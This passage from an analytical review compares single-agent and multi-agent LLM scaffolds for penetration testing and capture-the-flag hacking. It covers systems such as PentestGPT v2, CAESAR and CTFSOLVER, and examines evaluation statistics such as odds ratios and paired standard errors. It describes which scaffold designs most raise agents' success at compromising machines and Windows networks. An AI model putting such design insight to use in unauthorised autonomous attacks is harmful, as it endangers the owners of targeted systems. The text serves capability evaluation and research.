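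Deng and colleagues also state in their introduction that adding difficulty estimates to agents cut planning failures from 58% to 27% and left tool failures unchanged at 42%. The 27% and 42% add up to only 69%, so they can't both be shares of the remaining failures. They make sense as shares of the original failures, which would mean that nearly a third of the failed attempts became successes. But the paper does not describe the experiment or name the agents, models and tasks, so this is much weaker evidence than the test results.

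### What each part contributes

The ablation started from an agent with almost no scaffold and added one part at a time. Deng and colleagues give figures for just one model, GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning.

| Configuration | XBOW | Machines (of 13) | GOAD hosts (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare agent | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With tool layer | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With difficulty estimate and tree search | 77% | 11 | 3 |
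| With external memory (full system) | 85% | 12 | 4 |

Better tools account for 14 of the 31 points gained on XBOW but none of the gain on GOAD, as one would expect if short tasks mostly test tool use and long ones mostly test planning. The separate gains from the search and the memory, of one host or one machine, are too small to show which helped more. The comparison also favored the memory, because it replaced one that kept only recent entries. The total gain on GOAD is more certain, because the full system compromised the same four hosts in all three trials.

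The second row also provides a fairer comparison than the older systems. With the same model and tools, adding search and memory raised the XBOW score from 68% to 85%. That 17-point gain is smaller than the 24-point lead over PentestAgent, the best older system, because the bare agent with good tools already beat all the older systems on XBOW.

In the logs from the 13 machines, the original PentestGPT explored 3.2 branches per machine and went 12.4 steps deep on average before switching. PentestGPT v2 explored 7.8 branches and switched after 5.1 steps. On one hard machine, the original system found scrambled passwords and tried 47 times to recover them without changing its approach. PentestGPT v2 also failed at first, but the rising difficulty score made it look for another way past the login, which it found.

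The same rule caused the scaffold's only failure among the 13. PlayerTwo, another hard machine, used a custom protocol with no public documentation, and the scaffold dropped the correct route after three unsuccessful attempts. The score doesn't show whether a route is hopeless or needs a new idea. Deng and colleagues list creative attacks, deliberate deception by defenders and campaigns lasting weeks as problems that their design does not solve. Structure therefore doesn't necessarily help more on harder tasks. When a task is hard because the method is undocumented, a better model may help even if a better search does not.

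PentestGPT v2 also competed in a 2025 HackTheBox season with new machines. Using Claude Opus 4.1, it completed 10 of the 13 machines and ranked in the top 100 of 8,036 active participants. The solutions were not yet public, so the model is unlikely to have succeeded by recalling them. But no other scaffold ran with the same model, so the result doesn't measure what the structure added.

### A team of five roles

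*When LLMs Team Up* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct claim for teams. Its system, CAESAR, has five roles. A Detective collects evidence, a Strategist turns it into hypotheses, a General picks a plan within a budget, Executors carry it out, and a Validator checks the results. Only the Validator can write to the permanent knowledge base, a restriction meant to keep one agent's mistakes from misleading the others.

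Qi and colleagues tested four models, each as a team and as a single model, on 25 challenges from a 2021 competition, five from each of five categories. They ran each challenge five times in each setup. Averaging their per-challenge results gives the following success rates.

| Model | Team | Single model | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44.8% | 9.6% | 35.2 |
| Grok-4 | 35.2% | 9.6% | 25.6 |
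| Gemini 2.5 | 29.6% | 0.8% | 28.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.2% | 0.8% | 14.4 |

The team's lead was largest with GPT-5 and smallest with DeepSeek-R1, the weakest of the four models. Taken at face value, these figures contradict the idea that teams mainly make up for weak models.

The single model, however, was at a serious disadvantage because a human had to type its commands and paste back the output, while the multi-agent team ran its own commands. Qi and colleagues justify this by claiming that most current models cannot run terminal commands on their own in an integrated environment. GPT-5 could, since Bouchari and colleagues ran it as an autonomous single agent.

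Both sides had an hour per run, so time spent typing counted against the single model. Its average times ranged from about 45 to 86 minutes, compared with 21 to 36 for the team. With DeepSeek-R1, the single model's average exceeded an hour on all 25 challenges, although overrunning was supposed to count as failure. This is weak evidence of how well one agent would do if it could run its own commands.

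The team also carried its knowledge base from one run to the next on the same challenge, and Qi and colleagues describe nothing similar for the single model. With GPT-5, the team's success rate in reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) rose from near 0% in the first run to about 80% in the fifth. On web challenges it rose from about 40% to about 80%. The single model averaged 0% in reverse engineering and 28% on web challenges. In the first run, before the team could have learned from earlier attempts, its lead was close to zero in reverse engineering and about 12 points on web challenges. Most of the team's advantage in these two categories may come from keeping notes between attempts, which a single agent could also do.

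Some of the paper's claims also contradict its results. Qi and colleagues write that the Grok-4 team succeeded every time on one challenge, but their table gives a success rate of 60%. In a second experiment, on persuading a simulated person to reveal secrets, they conclude that the team was stealthier than the single model, but the target detected the team in six of ten rounds and the single model in two.

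### Whether better baselines would close the gap

Researchers who propose a new system seldom put as much effort into the systems they compare it with. Deng and colleagues used 30 separate logs to choose the settings of PentestGPT v2 and didn't tune the older systems this way. But the exact settings seem to matter little. Performance on those logs stayed between 70.8% and 73.8% with different weights in the difficulty formula, and fell to 68.4% when the difficulty penalty was removed from the tree search. Tuning that changes performance by only a few points can't explain PentestGPT v2's 24-point lead.

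The choice of baseline is a bigger problem. Even with the tool layer, the bare agent reached only 68% on XBOW, while Dhakal and colleagues' plain Codex averaged 79.8% with the same model. PentestGPT v2 averaged 83% over three trials, only about three points more than Codex. Codex already manages its own context and decides when to change course, so a good general-purpose coding agent may already provide much of the 17-point gain from search and memory.

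Another figure from the project supports the same conclusion. Deng and colleagues report on the tool's public page that PentestGPT solved 90 of the 104 XBOW challenges (86.5%) in December 2025. They don't name the model or say exactly which version they used. But the released tool takes Claude Code or Codex through a fixed series of stages, such as exploring the target and then attacking it. If that version produced the 86.5%, a coding agent with a simple pipeline did about as well as the difficulty-guided search. The original PentestGPT, a baseline in the paper, scored between 41% and 54%.

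In results published with the PentestGPT code in 2026, the developers also compared that pipeline with a stronger baseline, a single run of the bare coding agent, on ten medium and hard XBOW challenges. They gave both the same prompt content so that only the division into stages differed.

| Model | Pipeline | Single coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
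| GPT-5.5 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The single agent solved 22 of 40 and the pipeline solved 21. With the two GPT models, the single agent also used about 40% fewer tokens. The results for Opus and Sonnet fit the idea that weaker models gain more from structure, but those for GPT-5.4-mini do not. A difference of two challenges in ten could also easily be due to chance. The pipeline helped Sonnet partly by avoiding the time limit, which Sonnet tended to hit when it worked alone.

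This test shows that the benefit of a simple structure can disappear against a good baseline, even when the structure's developers run the comparison. It omitted the difficulty estimate and the tree search, which Deng and colleagues credit with solving planning problems. Neither this test nor Dhakal and colleagues' Codex runs used GOAD, so they leave open whether a good coding agent could get past the two hosts where the older systems stopped.

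## The case that only some structures keep their value

In the PentestGPT developers' own test, a fixed pipeline did no better overall than a single coding agent. But in Deng and colleagues' ablation, adding search and memory to a bare agent with good tools raised its score by 17 points. Both results make sense if some parts of a scaffold lose their value faster than others.

On this intermediate view, fixed roles lose their value first. A designer who creates a separate scanner, planner and reviewer assumes that one model would not do those jobs well, or in the right order, on its own. That guidance matters less for a better model. Parallel attempts should stay useful for longer, because a target can have several possible routes of attack and even an expert may not know in advance which one works. A shared record should stay useful wherever an attack combines findings from different places.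 If the model itself decides when to hand work to a sub-agent, it can delegate only as much as is useful.

If this is right, teams that run on the same base model should differ widely depending on how they divide the work and pass on what they find.

### Thirteen frameworks on one base model

Peng and colleagues tested 13 open-source frameworks on 22 XBOW challenges, twice each. Each success earned 2 points on the nine easy challenges, 3 on the nine medium ones and 5 on the four hard ones, so the maximum score over both runs was 130. Every framework ran on DeepSeek-Chat v3.2. The researchers also built two baselines from the general-purpose coding agents Kimi CLI and Claude Code, adding only a short prompt and basic tools.

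Three of the 13 systems behaved as single agents. Two of these, XBow-Comp and CyberStrike, had a second agent available but never called it in the main comparison. The other ten divided the work and count as teams here. The number of successful runs in the last column is calculated from the points each system earned at each difficulty level.

| System | Kind | Score (of 130) | Successful runs (of 44) |
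|---|---|---|---|
| CTFSOLVER | Team | 88 | 34 |
| LuaN1ao | Team | 83 | 30 |
| XBow-Comp | Single agent | 77 | 30 |
| SickHackShark | Team | 77 | 29 |
| Kimi CLI | Baseline | 72 | 29 |
| Claude Code | Baseline | 69 | 27 |
| Tinyctfer | Single agent | 68 | 27 |
| CyberStrike | Single agent | 55 | 23 |
| newmapta | Team | 54 | 23 |
| H-Pentest | Team | 48 | 20 |
| Cruiser | Team | 42 | 17 |
| CHYing | Team | 40 | 17 |
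| sub-agent-autopt | Team | 32 | 13 |
| VulnBot | Team | 27 | 12 |
| PentestGPT (automated version) | Team | 18 | 9 |

The teams scored from 18 to 88, so knowing that a system is a team does little to predict its score. Seven of the ten scored well below both baselines. Averaging all ten would make teams look like a bad idea, while using only CTFSOLVER for the comparison would make them look like a good one.

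The order at the top is less certain than it looks from the scores. LuaN1ao had 30 successful runs, the same as XBow-Comp and one more than the Kimi baseline. It came second because it did better on the hard challenges, which earn more points. CTFSOLVER had a clearer lead, with 34 successful runs. But when Peng and colleagues removed the frameworks' databases of security knowledge, LuaN1ao's score rose to 90 and CTFSOLVER's fell to 84, which reversed their order.

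The same experiment suggests that supplying general advice is one of the functions that have mostly lost their value, though specific, checked information is still useful. Four of the six frameworks did better without their knowledge databases. Cruiser gained the most, rising from 42 to 57, because its database had led it to try a few example passwords instead of the right ones. CTFSOLVER and XBow-Comp did worse without theirs, by 4 and 6 points. CTFSOLVER's database contained ready-made tests for known vulnerabilities, which it ran automatically on every page it found. These tests helped consistently on one challenge that depended on a specific published flaw.

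### Why most of the teams failed

The researchers read all 660 logs from the main comparison to find out what had gone wrong. They concluded that the main problem for many frameworks was poor memory management.

CHYing kept only the ten latest messages in its history, so it lost early discoveries and repeated old attempts. Its code included a tool for saving important findings, but none of the agents were connected to it. H-Pentest condensed its history whenever it passed 6,400 tokens, often before the agents had followed up on its clues. In sub-agent-autopt, a failed executor returned so little information that the planner assigned nearly the same task again. Sub-agent-autopt solved only one hard challenge, which took 801 tool calls.

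Other teams had too many advisers, or advisers whose advice often went unused. H-Pentest had three planners, which could send the executor conflicting suggestions at the same stage. CHYing's planner usually proposed two routes, but the agent in charge often just took the first. Cruiser's reviewer wrote four-step plans, but the executor usually carried out only one step before the reviewer wrote another plan. The unused plans piled up in the context window.

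VulnBot had a different problem because it moves through information gathering, scanning and exploitation in a fixed order. If the first phase misses something, the later phases lack that information, however well they adjust their own plans.

Most of these faults come from how designers divided the work, and a stronger model would not necessarily fix them. For example, a stronger planner still could not use a finding that the scaffold had deleted.

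### What the better teams did

CTFSOLVER starts with one agent that explores the website and suggests possible weaknesses. Several identical agents then pursue different suggestions at the same time, and the scaffold stops the rest as soon as one finds the flag. The agents rarely exchange messages, so they have few chances to lose information or contradict each other. Each also has a small task and a short turn limit, which usually keeps its record from overflowing.

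Peng and colleagues describe this phase as more like several single agents running side by side than close teamwork. But the attempts aren't fully independent, because the first agent gives each one a different starting point. The agents should therefore be less likely to repeat the same mistake than agents that all start from the same prompt.

LuaN1ao relies on a shared record instead. It keeps one graph of tasks, which shows what the agents have done and what remains, and a second graph of confirmed findings and how they relate. After each step, the scaffold updates these graphs, and the agents use them to choose what to do next. This helped most on challenges that required combining several findings. SickHackShark uses a simpler record, adding important findings to a list of notes that it puts into the model's context at every turn.

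The model in Tinyctfer, a single-agent scaffold, could also write notes and often did, but it read them back in only two logs. In one it was summarising a finished run, and in the other the notes misled it. A record seems to help much more when the scaffold shows it to the model than when the model has to look it up itself.

Even that doesn't guarantee that the model will use what it sees. On one easy challenge, LuaN1ao had already gathered the information it needed from the home page but ignored it and kept trying to gain more access.

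These explanations are plausible, but they come from reading logs and code rather than changing one part at a time. Peng and colleagues did not run CTFSOLVER with its parallel agents switched off or LuaN1ao without its graphs. The frameworks also had different tools and prompts. CTFSOLVER's lead might shrink if the Kimi baseline had the same number of parallel attempts.

### When agents have something to tell each other

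There is also a theoretical reason to expect a shared record to outlast fixed roles. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, a method for comparing multi-agent systems with single agents, sets out a condition that communication must meet before it can add information. Let Y be the correct answer, X₀ the evidence that every agent sees, and X₁ to X_K the evidence that only agents 1 to K see. Suppose that

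I(Y; X₁, …, X_K | X₀) = 0,

which means that someone who already knows X₀ would learn nothing more about the answer from the agents' private evidence. The agents' messages can't then add any information about the answer, however long they talk.

A planner, a critic and an expert that all read the same record have no new evidence to give each other. They may still reach a better answer by thinking longer, but a single agent could also think longer. Agents that have examined different parts of a target can share new evidence, because each has seen results that the others have not.

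Pieces of evidence may be useless until someone combines them. Suppose three agents each see one coin toss and must work out whether the number of heads is odd. They can do no better than guess until they combine all three results. Similarly, an attack might need a password from one machine, an address from another and a permission from a third. A shared record brings these pieces together, whereas a planner that receives only short reports may discard each one as unimportant.

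The condition is necessary but not sufficient. In one of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiments with an open-weight model, each agent held only part of the evidence for a four-option question. After debating, the agents did worse than random guessing because they failed to use what the others knew. The proof also assumes an ideal reader and no feedback from outside tools, so it can't be used to predict how much a real hacking team would gain.

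### The same frameworks with other models

If parallel attempts keep their value, CTFSOLVER should still outperform a single agent when both use a stronger model. Peng and colleagues tested this with only one pair of frameworks, CTFSOLVER and XBow-Comp.

| Base model | CTFSOLVER | XBow-Comp | CTFSOLVER's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat v3.2 | 88 | 77 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner v3.2 | 91 | 68 | 23 |
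| GPT-5.2 | 74 | 55 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84 | 94 | −10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 106 | 99 | 7 |

The order held for four of the five models and reversed with Gemini. CTFSOLVER also had its two smallest leads with the two models that did best in XBow-Comp. This fits the idea that the multi-agent advantage shrinks as models improve, but chance can also produce this pattern. If a single agent has an unlucky pair of runs, its score falls and the team's lead grows by the same amount.

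Based on the logs, some of the differences seem to have little to do with teamwork. XBow-Comp ends a run when the model replies without calling a tool. GPT-5.2 tended to reply this way early, on some challenges after about 20 of the 100 turns allowed. A team without this rule would have had a larger lead, even if its agents had not helped each other.

Gemini had the opposite problem in CTFSOLVER. It scored nothing on the hard challenges, compared with 15 points in XBow-Comp, a difference larger than its overall deficit of 10 points. Peng and colleagues attribute its failures mainly to CTFSOLVER's turn limit. On one challenge, Gemini had already found the weakness when it ran out of turns. The short limit keeps each agent's record small, but it can also stop a model that would have succeeded with more turns.

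No one has run the other 11 frameworks with these models. Teams such as CHYing and VulnBot got their low scores with DeepSeek-Chat v3.2, and a stronger model could change the ranking. CTFSOLVER with Opus 4.6 got the highest score in the study, so a good team structure and a strong model can work well together. But it led XBow-Comp by only 7 points out of 130, little more than one success on a hard task is worth.

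### The 45% threshold

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to find a general rule for when teams help. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the first kind of team, agents worked alone and a final step merged their answers. In the second, agents debated as equals. The third had a central planner, and the fourth had a planner but also let the other agents message each other directly. They kept prompts and tools the same and matched the maximum number of steps, so that a team could not win simply by doing more.

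None of the six benchmarks focused on hacking, although Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks, includes some security work. The table compares average success for the single agent and the team with a central planner.

| Tasks | Single agent | Team with planner | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.1 |
| Command-line jobs (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | 27.8% | −6.6 |
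| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 34.9% | 63.1% | +28.2 |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | 50.6% | −1.6 |
| Crafting in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | −28.6 |
| Office tasks (WorkBench) | 62.9% | 62.1% | −0.8 |

Using several agents helped most in the financial tasks, where one agent could read the news, another the company's filings and a third its operations, and the planner could then combine three useful reports. It hurt most in the crafting tasks. In one of these, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which everyone could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work.

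Hacking involves both kinds of work. Checking many pages of a website for different weaknesses resembles the financial tasks, while following one weakness through to the end resembles the crafting tasks. This fits CTFSOLVER's design, which divides the search among several agents but assigns each attempt to a single agent.

Kim and colleagues then fitted a regression to all 260 combinations of model, structure and task set. They report that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of the tasks. An expanded version of the paper keeps this figure. The threshold comes from two terms. One adds 0.040 for a larger number of agents, and the other subtracts 0.236 multiplied by the single agent's score, P. The model uses a standardised scale on which 0 is the average, so the terms cancel at

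P* = 0.040 / 0.236 ≈ 0.17,

or slightly above average. Kim and colleagues convert this to roughly 45%.

The exact threshold is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the first term runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so its true value could well be zero, which would put the threshold at the average single-agent score for this mix of tasks. Even if the second term were exactly right, the uncertainty in the first would allow a threshold anywhere from about 0.3 standard deviations below that average to 0.7 above it.

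The second term is also uncertain, because the 260 results come from only six sets of tasks, and results from the same set tend to resemble each other. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the term was no longer statistically significant. The single agent's score remained a significant predictor by itself, but that mainly shows that teams do better on tasks where single agents also do better, and it doesn't show that teams stop helping.

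Kim and colleagues also report that the threshold correctly predicted, in 15 of 16 pairings of model and task set, whether the best team would beat the single agent. Each pairing had only 20 tasks, with an uncertainty of about 20 points either way, and both task sets were among the six used in the regression.

The averages in the table support a looser rule, since the team with a planner never gained when the single agent scored above 45%. Below that level, it gained substantially on only one of the three sets. Even the looser rule does not hold for every structure. On the office tasks, where the single agent scored above 45%, a team of debating equals scored 66.4%, 3.5 points more than the single agent.

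Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the threshold on simulated customer service. They registered their plan in advance and gave the team of agents a fixed budget based on what the single agent had used. The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and task that passed their basic checks, and tied in the other. In the two combinations where the threshold predicted a gain, the team lost by 13 and 22 points.

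That team clearly failed, but its failure does not clearly count against the rule. The planner never saw the descriptions of the tools that another agent would use, and when the planner ordered changes to records, that agent followed the orders exactly only about a quarter of the time. Yang and Shi built a fix but did not run the full test with it. Like several of the hacking teams, theirs may have failed because one agent lacked information that another had.

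Applied to hacking, the 45% rule would have wrongly predicted CTFSOLVER's result. The Kimi baseline succeeded in 66% of its runs, well above the threshold, yet CTFSOLVER succeeded in 77%. But CTFSOLVER was the best of ten teams and had different tools from the baseline, so this was not a controlled test of the rule. Seven of the ten teams did worse than the baselines, as the rule would suggest.

Kim and colleagues' finding about agents working separately is especially hard to apply to hacking. Groups of these agents did worst of all, succeeding on 37.0% of tasks on average compared with 46.6% for a single agent, because the final step merged their answers without checking them. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the scaffold can check each answer, and one agent's correct flag counts even if four others fail. Parallel attempts should therefore do much better there than in Kim and colleagues'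 tests.

### Scaffolds that help one model and hinder another

The different effects of CTFSOLVER on Gemini and GPT-5.2 are not unusual. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed results for 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs the same models in more than one scaffold. Its tasks include programming, science and web research, but not hacking.

Switching from a general scaffold to a specialised one made the models more accurate and cheaper to run on a set of scientific programming tasks. A similar switch on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, helped some models and hurt others. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the ranking of models often changed substantially with the scaffold. After they accounted for price and task set, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in performance than the choice of model.

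The analysis could not separate the effects of tools, memory, prompts and calls to other models, so it does not measure the effect of teamwork. Most of the specialised scaffolds also appeared on only one task set, which makes it harder to tell a good scaffold from one that only fits its test. But the results suggest that no single curve describes how a scaffold's value changes as models improve. Two models of similar strength can gain different amounts from a scaffold because one follows its conventions and the other does not.

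A larger hacking test suggests that tools are another source of variation. *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks* (2026) reports results for ten models from seven companies on all 200 challenges in NYU CTF Bench. The researchers started with the team scaffold D-CIPHER, gave it an environment with more than 100 installed security tools, and added agents that find suitable tools during a run. Claude Opus 4.5 solved the most challenges, and the researchers concluded that the tools and the choice of model affected success most.

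That conclusion suggests that dividing the work among agents may matter less, but it doesn't measure the multi-agent advantage. A planner might add the same number of successes to every model and still have a smaller effect than replacing a weak model with a strong one.

More tools are not always better, either. Peng and colleagues ran CyberStrike with two sets of tools, and it scored 55 with 30 tools and 58 with 115. On one challenge, the 115-tool version never used the specialised tool that fitted the task and spent most of its turns on general ones. The benefit probably comes from having the few tools that a challenge requires, which would also explain why a coding agent with a command line can compete with much more elaborate systems.

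### Delegation that the model chooses

Some coding agents include a tool for starting a sub-agent. The main agent, rather than the designer, decides during the task which parts to hand over, if any. It can do an easy task alone and call for help on a difficult one. In principle, this avoids the unnecessary division of work that hurt Kim and colleagues' crafting teams.

In the hacking tests, models rarely used sub-agents when they had the option. Claude Code seldom started them in the tests by Bouchari and colleagues. In Peng and colleagues' tests, XBow-Comp called its sub-agent only when running on Opus 4.6, one of five base models, and then only on a few of the harder challenges.

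On one hard challenge, Opus had identified the kind of weakness but had built up a long record of failed attempts. It handed the remaining work to a sub-agent, which started with an empty memory and solved the challenge. Peng and colleagues think the fresh start helped by removing irrelevant material. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro also solved this challenge in XBow-Comp without a sub-agent. There is no run of Opus with the sub-agent switched off, so it is unclear how many of its 99 points depended on delegation.

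The models that never delegated may not have needed to, or they may have failed to recognize when it would help. The second explanation is credible because they also made limited use of other optional tools. Tinyctfer's model hardly ever read its own notes, and LuaN1ao's agents searched their knowledge database in only half of their logs. Low use of sub-agents is therefore weak evidence that delegation has no value, since these models may have had little training in when to delegate.

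Training could help models use sub-agents better. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a company such as Anthropic can train its models inside its own coding agent while adapting the agent to the models. A model trained this way could learn when a separate memory is useful enough to justify explaining the task to another agent. If so, tests of models from early 2026 or earlier may underestimate how much later models gain from sub-agents.

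The multi-agent advantage is also harder to measure when the model itself delegates. XBow-Comp ran as a single agent with DeepSeek but sometimes as a team with Opus, although its code had not changed. CTFSOLVER's 7-point lead with Opus is therefore partly a lead over another team. To measure what delegation adds, a researcher would have to run the same model and scaffold with the sub-agent tool disabled.

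## How to tell whether the advantage has shrunk

Whether the multi-agent advantage has shrunk depends partly on how one measures it. Suppose that a single agent solves a share s of the tasks and a team with the same model solves a share t. The difference, which this account has used so far, is t − s. The ratio is t / s. The odds ratio compares the odds of success, meaning the share of tasks solved divided by the share not solved:

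odds ratio = [t / (1 − t)] / [s / (1 − s)].

If the team has no advantage, the difference is 0 and the other two measures are 1.

The table applies all three to the XBOW results of Deng and colleagues, who ran each of five hacking systems with the same four models. The table compares the three multi-agent systems with AutoPT, the only autonomous single agent of the five.

| Team | Model | Team | AutoPT | Difference in points | Ratio | Odds ratio |
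|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulnBot | GPT-4o | 39% | 28% | 11 | 1.39 | 1.64 |
| VulnBot | GPT-5 | 45% | 40% | 5 | 1.13 | 1.23 |
| PentestAgent | GPT-4o | 34% | 28% | 6 | 1.21 | 1.32 |
| PentestAgent | GPT-5 | 49% | 40% | 9 | 1.23 | 1.44 |
| Cochise | GPT-4o | 34% | 28% | 6 | 1.21 | 1.32 |
| Cochise | GPT-5 | 43% | 40% | 3 | 1.08 | 1.13 |

VulnBot's lead fell by more than half, while PentestAgent's grew by half. Someone who looked at only one team could cite the study as evidence that the advantage shrank or that it grew. The average lead across the three teams fell by 2 points.

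The three measures move in the same direction for each team in this table, but they don't always agree. In a later round with GPT-5.2 and extended reasoning, PentestAgent solved 61% of the challenges and AutoPT solved 50%. PentestAgent's lead was 11 points, nearly twice its lead with GPT-4o, and its odds ratio rose to 1.56. But the ratio of the two solve rates was 1.22, almost the same as before.

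The difference is probably the most useful measure for judging dangerous capabilities, because it measures how far a single-agent test would underestimate the model. The odds ratio is better for comparing models or test sets with very different success rates, since it doesn't have to shrink as scores approach 100%.

### Checking the claim of convergence

Deng and colleagues write in their introduction that the gaps between systems shrink by over half from GPT-4o to GPT-5. On XBOW, the relative spread fell by slightly less than half, while the range in percentage points fell by only a quarter.

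Much of the fall in the relative spread comes from dividing by the lowest score, which rose from 27% to 40%. If every system had gained 13 points, the range would have stayed at 12 points, but the relative spread would still have fallen from 44% to 30%.

Their results with newer models don't continue the trend. With GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, each with and without extended reasoning, VulnBot led AutoPT by 5 to 7 points and PentestAgent led it by 8 to 11. The two teams' average lead was 8.5 points with GPT-4o, 7 with GPT-5 and between 6.5 and 8.5 in the six newer settings. VulnBot's lead fell once and then stayed about the same, while PentestAgent's was larger in every newer setting than with GPT-4o.

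On the 13 practice machines, the range across all five systems, including Cochise, widened from 4–6 machines with GPT-4o to 4–8 with GPT-5, but this doesn't mean that teams gained on single agents. VulnBot and PentestAgent both led AutoPT by two machines with GPT-4o. With GPT-5, VulnBot led by one and PentestAgent tied, which fits a shrinking advantage, but with GPT-5.2 both led by two again.

On the GOAD network, the best team, Cochise, led AutoPT by one host with GPT-4o and with GPT-5, and the other two teams tied with AutoPT. Deng and colleagues attribute Cochise's results there to its built-in techniques for attacking Windows networks, so its lead may have little to do with dividing the work among agents.

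### How much of the change could be chance

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of testing language models, treats the tasks in a test as a random sample from a larger pool of similar tasks. A score p on n tasks then has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n).

For the XBOW scores in the table, this is between 4 and 5 points. A change in the lead depends on four scores, the team's and the single agent's with each model. If the four are independent, the squares of their errors add up. For VulnBot, the standard error of the change is

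√(4.40² + 4.78² + 4.80² + 4.88²) ≈ 9.4 points.

VulnBot's lead fell by 6 points (95% confidence interval −24.5 to +12.5), and PentestAgent's rose by 3 points (about −15 to about +21). Both intervals include zero, so neither result is distinguishable from no change.

This calculation is too pessimistic, because all the systems attempted the same 104 challenges. If a challenge is easy for both VulnBot and AutoPT, it raises both scores and has no effect on the gap. A paired analysis takes advantage of this by comparing the systems task by task. With T as the share that only the team solves and L as the share that only the single agent solves, the standard error of the team's lead is

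√((T + L − (T − L)²) / n).

The standard error of VulnBot's 11-point lead with GPT-4o depends on how much the two systems' successes overlapped. If one system's success on a challenge was unrelated to the other's, T would be about 28% and L about 17%. The standard error would then be 6.5 points, and the lead could easily be due to chance. But if T was 15% and L was 4%, the standard error would be only 4.1 points, and the lead would be clearly greater than zero. Deng and colleagues' paper gives only the totals, so it doesn't show which case is closer to the truth.

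Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, made paired comparisons between models on many test sets. The variance of a paired difference was usually about the same as that of a single score, which is half what it would be if the two scores were independent. If pairing also halved the variance of a change in the lead, the standard error for VulnBot would fall from 9.4 to about 6.7 points, which is still too large to detect a change of 6 points.

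Averaging over repeated runs can reduce the error further. It reduces the uncertainty that arises because a model can succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time, but not the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Wang calculates that without pairing, two models with scores near 50% on HumanEval, which has 164 problems, must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4.

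In Deng and colleagues' later tests, a system's XBOW score typically varied by about 2 points between trials. If the same was true with GPT-4o and GPT-5, the run-to-run error in the change in VulnBot's lead would be 3 or 4 points. The lead may therefore really have shrunk on these 104 challenges, although even that is borderline. It is much less certain that it would also have shrunk on another 104 web challenges.

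With very few tasks, even a large effect can fail to reach statistical significance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test of three models on 15 customer-service tasks in which only the scaffold changed. GPT-4o's success rate differed by 27 points between its best and worst scaffolds. It solved six tasks only with the best scaffold and two only with the worst. If the two scaffolds were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven 29% of the time.

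### Ceilings and floors

On a fixed set of tasks, a multi-agent team's lead must shrink to zero as the single agent's success rate approaches 100%. The next table shows how the lead changes as the single agent improves if the odds ratio stays at 1.64, VulnBot's value with GPT-4o.

| Single agent | Team | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 3 | 1.59 |
| 28% | 39% | 11 | 1.39 |
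| 50% | 62% | 12 | 1.24 |
| 75% | 83% | 8 | 1.11 |
| 90% | 94% | 4 | 1.04 |

The lead in points rises and then falls, although the team multiplies the odds of success by the same amount throughout.

One can use the odds ratio to check whether a ceiling explains a particular decline. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, the team's lead on HumanEval fell from 20.7 points to 3.0 and the odds ratio fell from 3.5 to 1.5, so a ceiling doesn't explain the whole decline. But if both comparisons used all 164 problems, the fall in the odds ratio is not quite statistically significant in an unpaired analysis.

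An easy test gives an imprecise estimate of the team's advantage, even when the advantage is expressed as an odds ratio. In the last row of the table, the two systems would differ by only about four challenges out of 104. If their scores are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the odds ratio would run from roughly 0.6 to 4.5, so the team could be worthless or very useful.

A ceiling can also lie well below 100%. Bouchari and colleagues' designs, for example, may have tied at 19 of 30 challenges partly because they lacked the same tools. Floors cause a similar problem. With GPT-4o, four of Deng and colleagues' five systems compromised no GOAD hosts, so the GOAD results can't be used to tell whether one of those four was better than another.

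Two systems can have equal totals but solve different tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study of a test set called CORE-Bench, found that different scaffolds could still solve different tasks with the same model after overall accuracy had levelled off. T and L can therefore both be substantial even when their difference is zero. An assessor who saw only the totals would conclude that the team added nothing, even though running both the team and the single agent would solve more tasks than running the single agent alone.

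### The best of several attempts

Many hacking studies count a challenge as solved if at least one of several attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Counting a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds can make a constant advantage look as if it is shrinking. Suppose a weak model succeeds in 10% of its runs as a single agent and 20% as a team. Within three attempts, it succeeds 27% of the time as a single agent and 49% as a team. A strong model with success rates of 60% and 70% per run would reach 94% and 97% within three attempts. The team's lead per run is 10 points for both models, but its lead within three attempts is 22 points for the weak model and less than 4 for the strong one.

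The example assumes that all tasks are equally hard. In practice, some tasks are nearly impossible for a given system, and extra attempts don't help much with those. But the choice of measure matters. In Bouchari and colleagues' tests with GPT-5, the full team had a nine-point lead in results per run but no lead in the number of challenges solved at least once.

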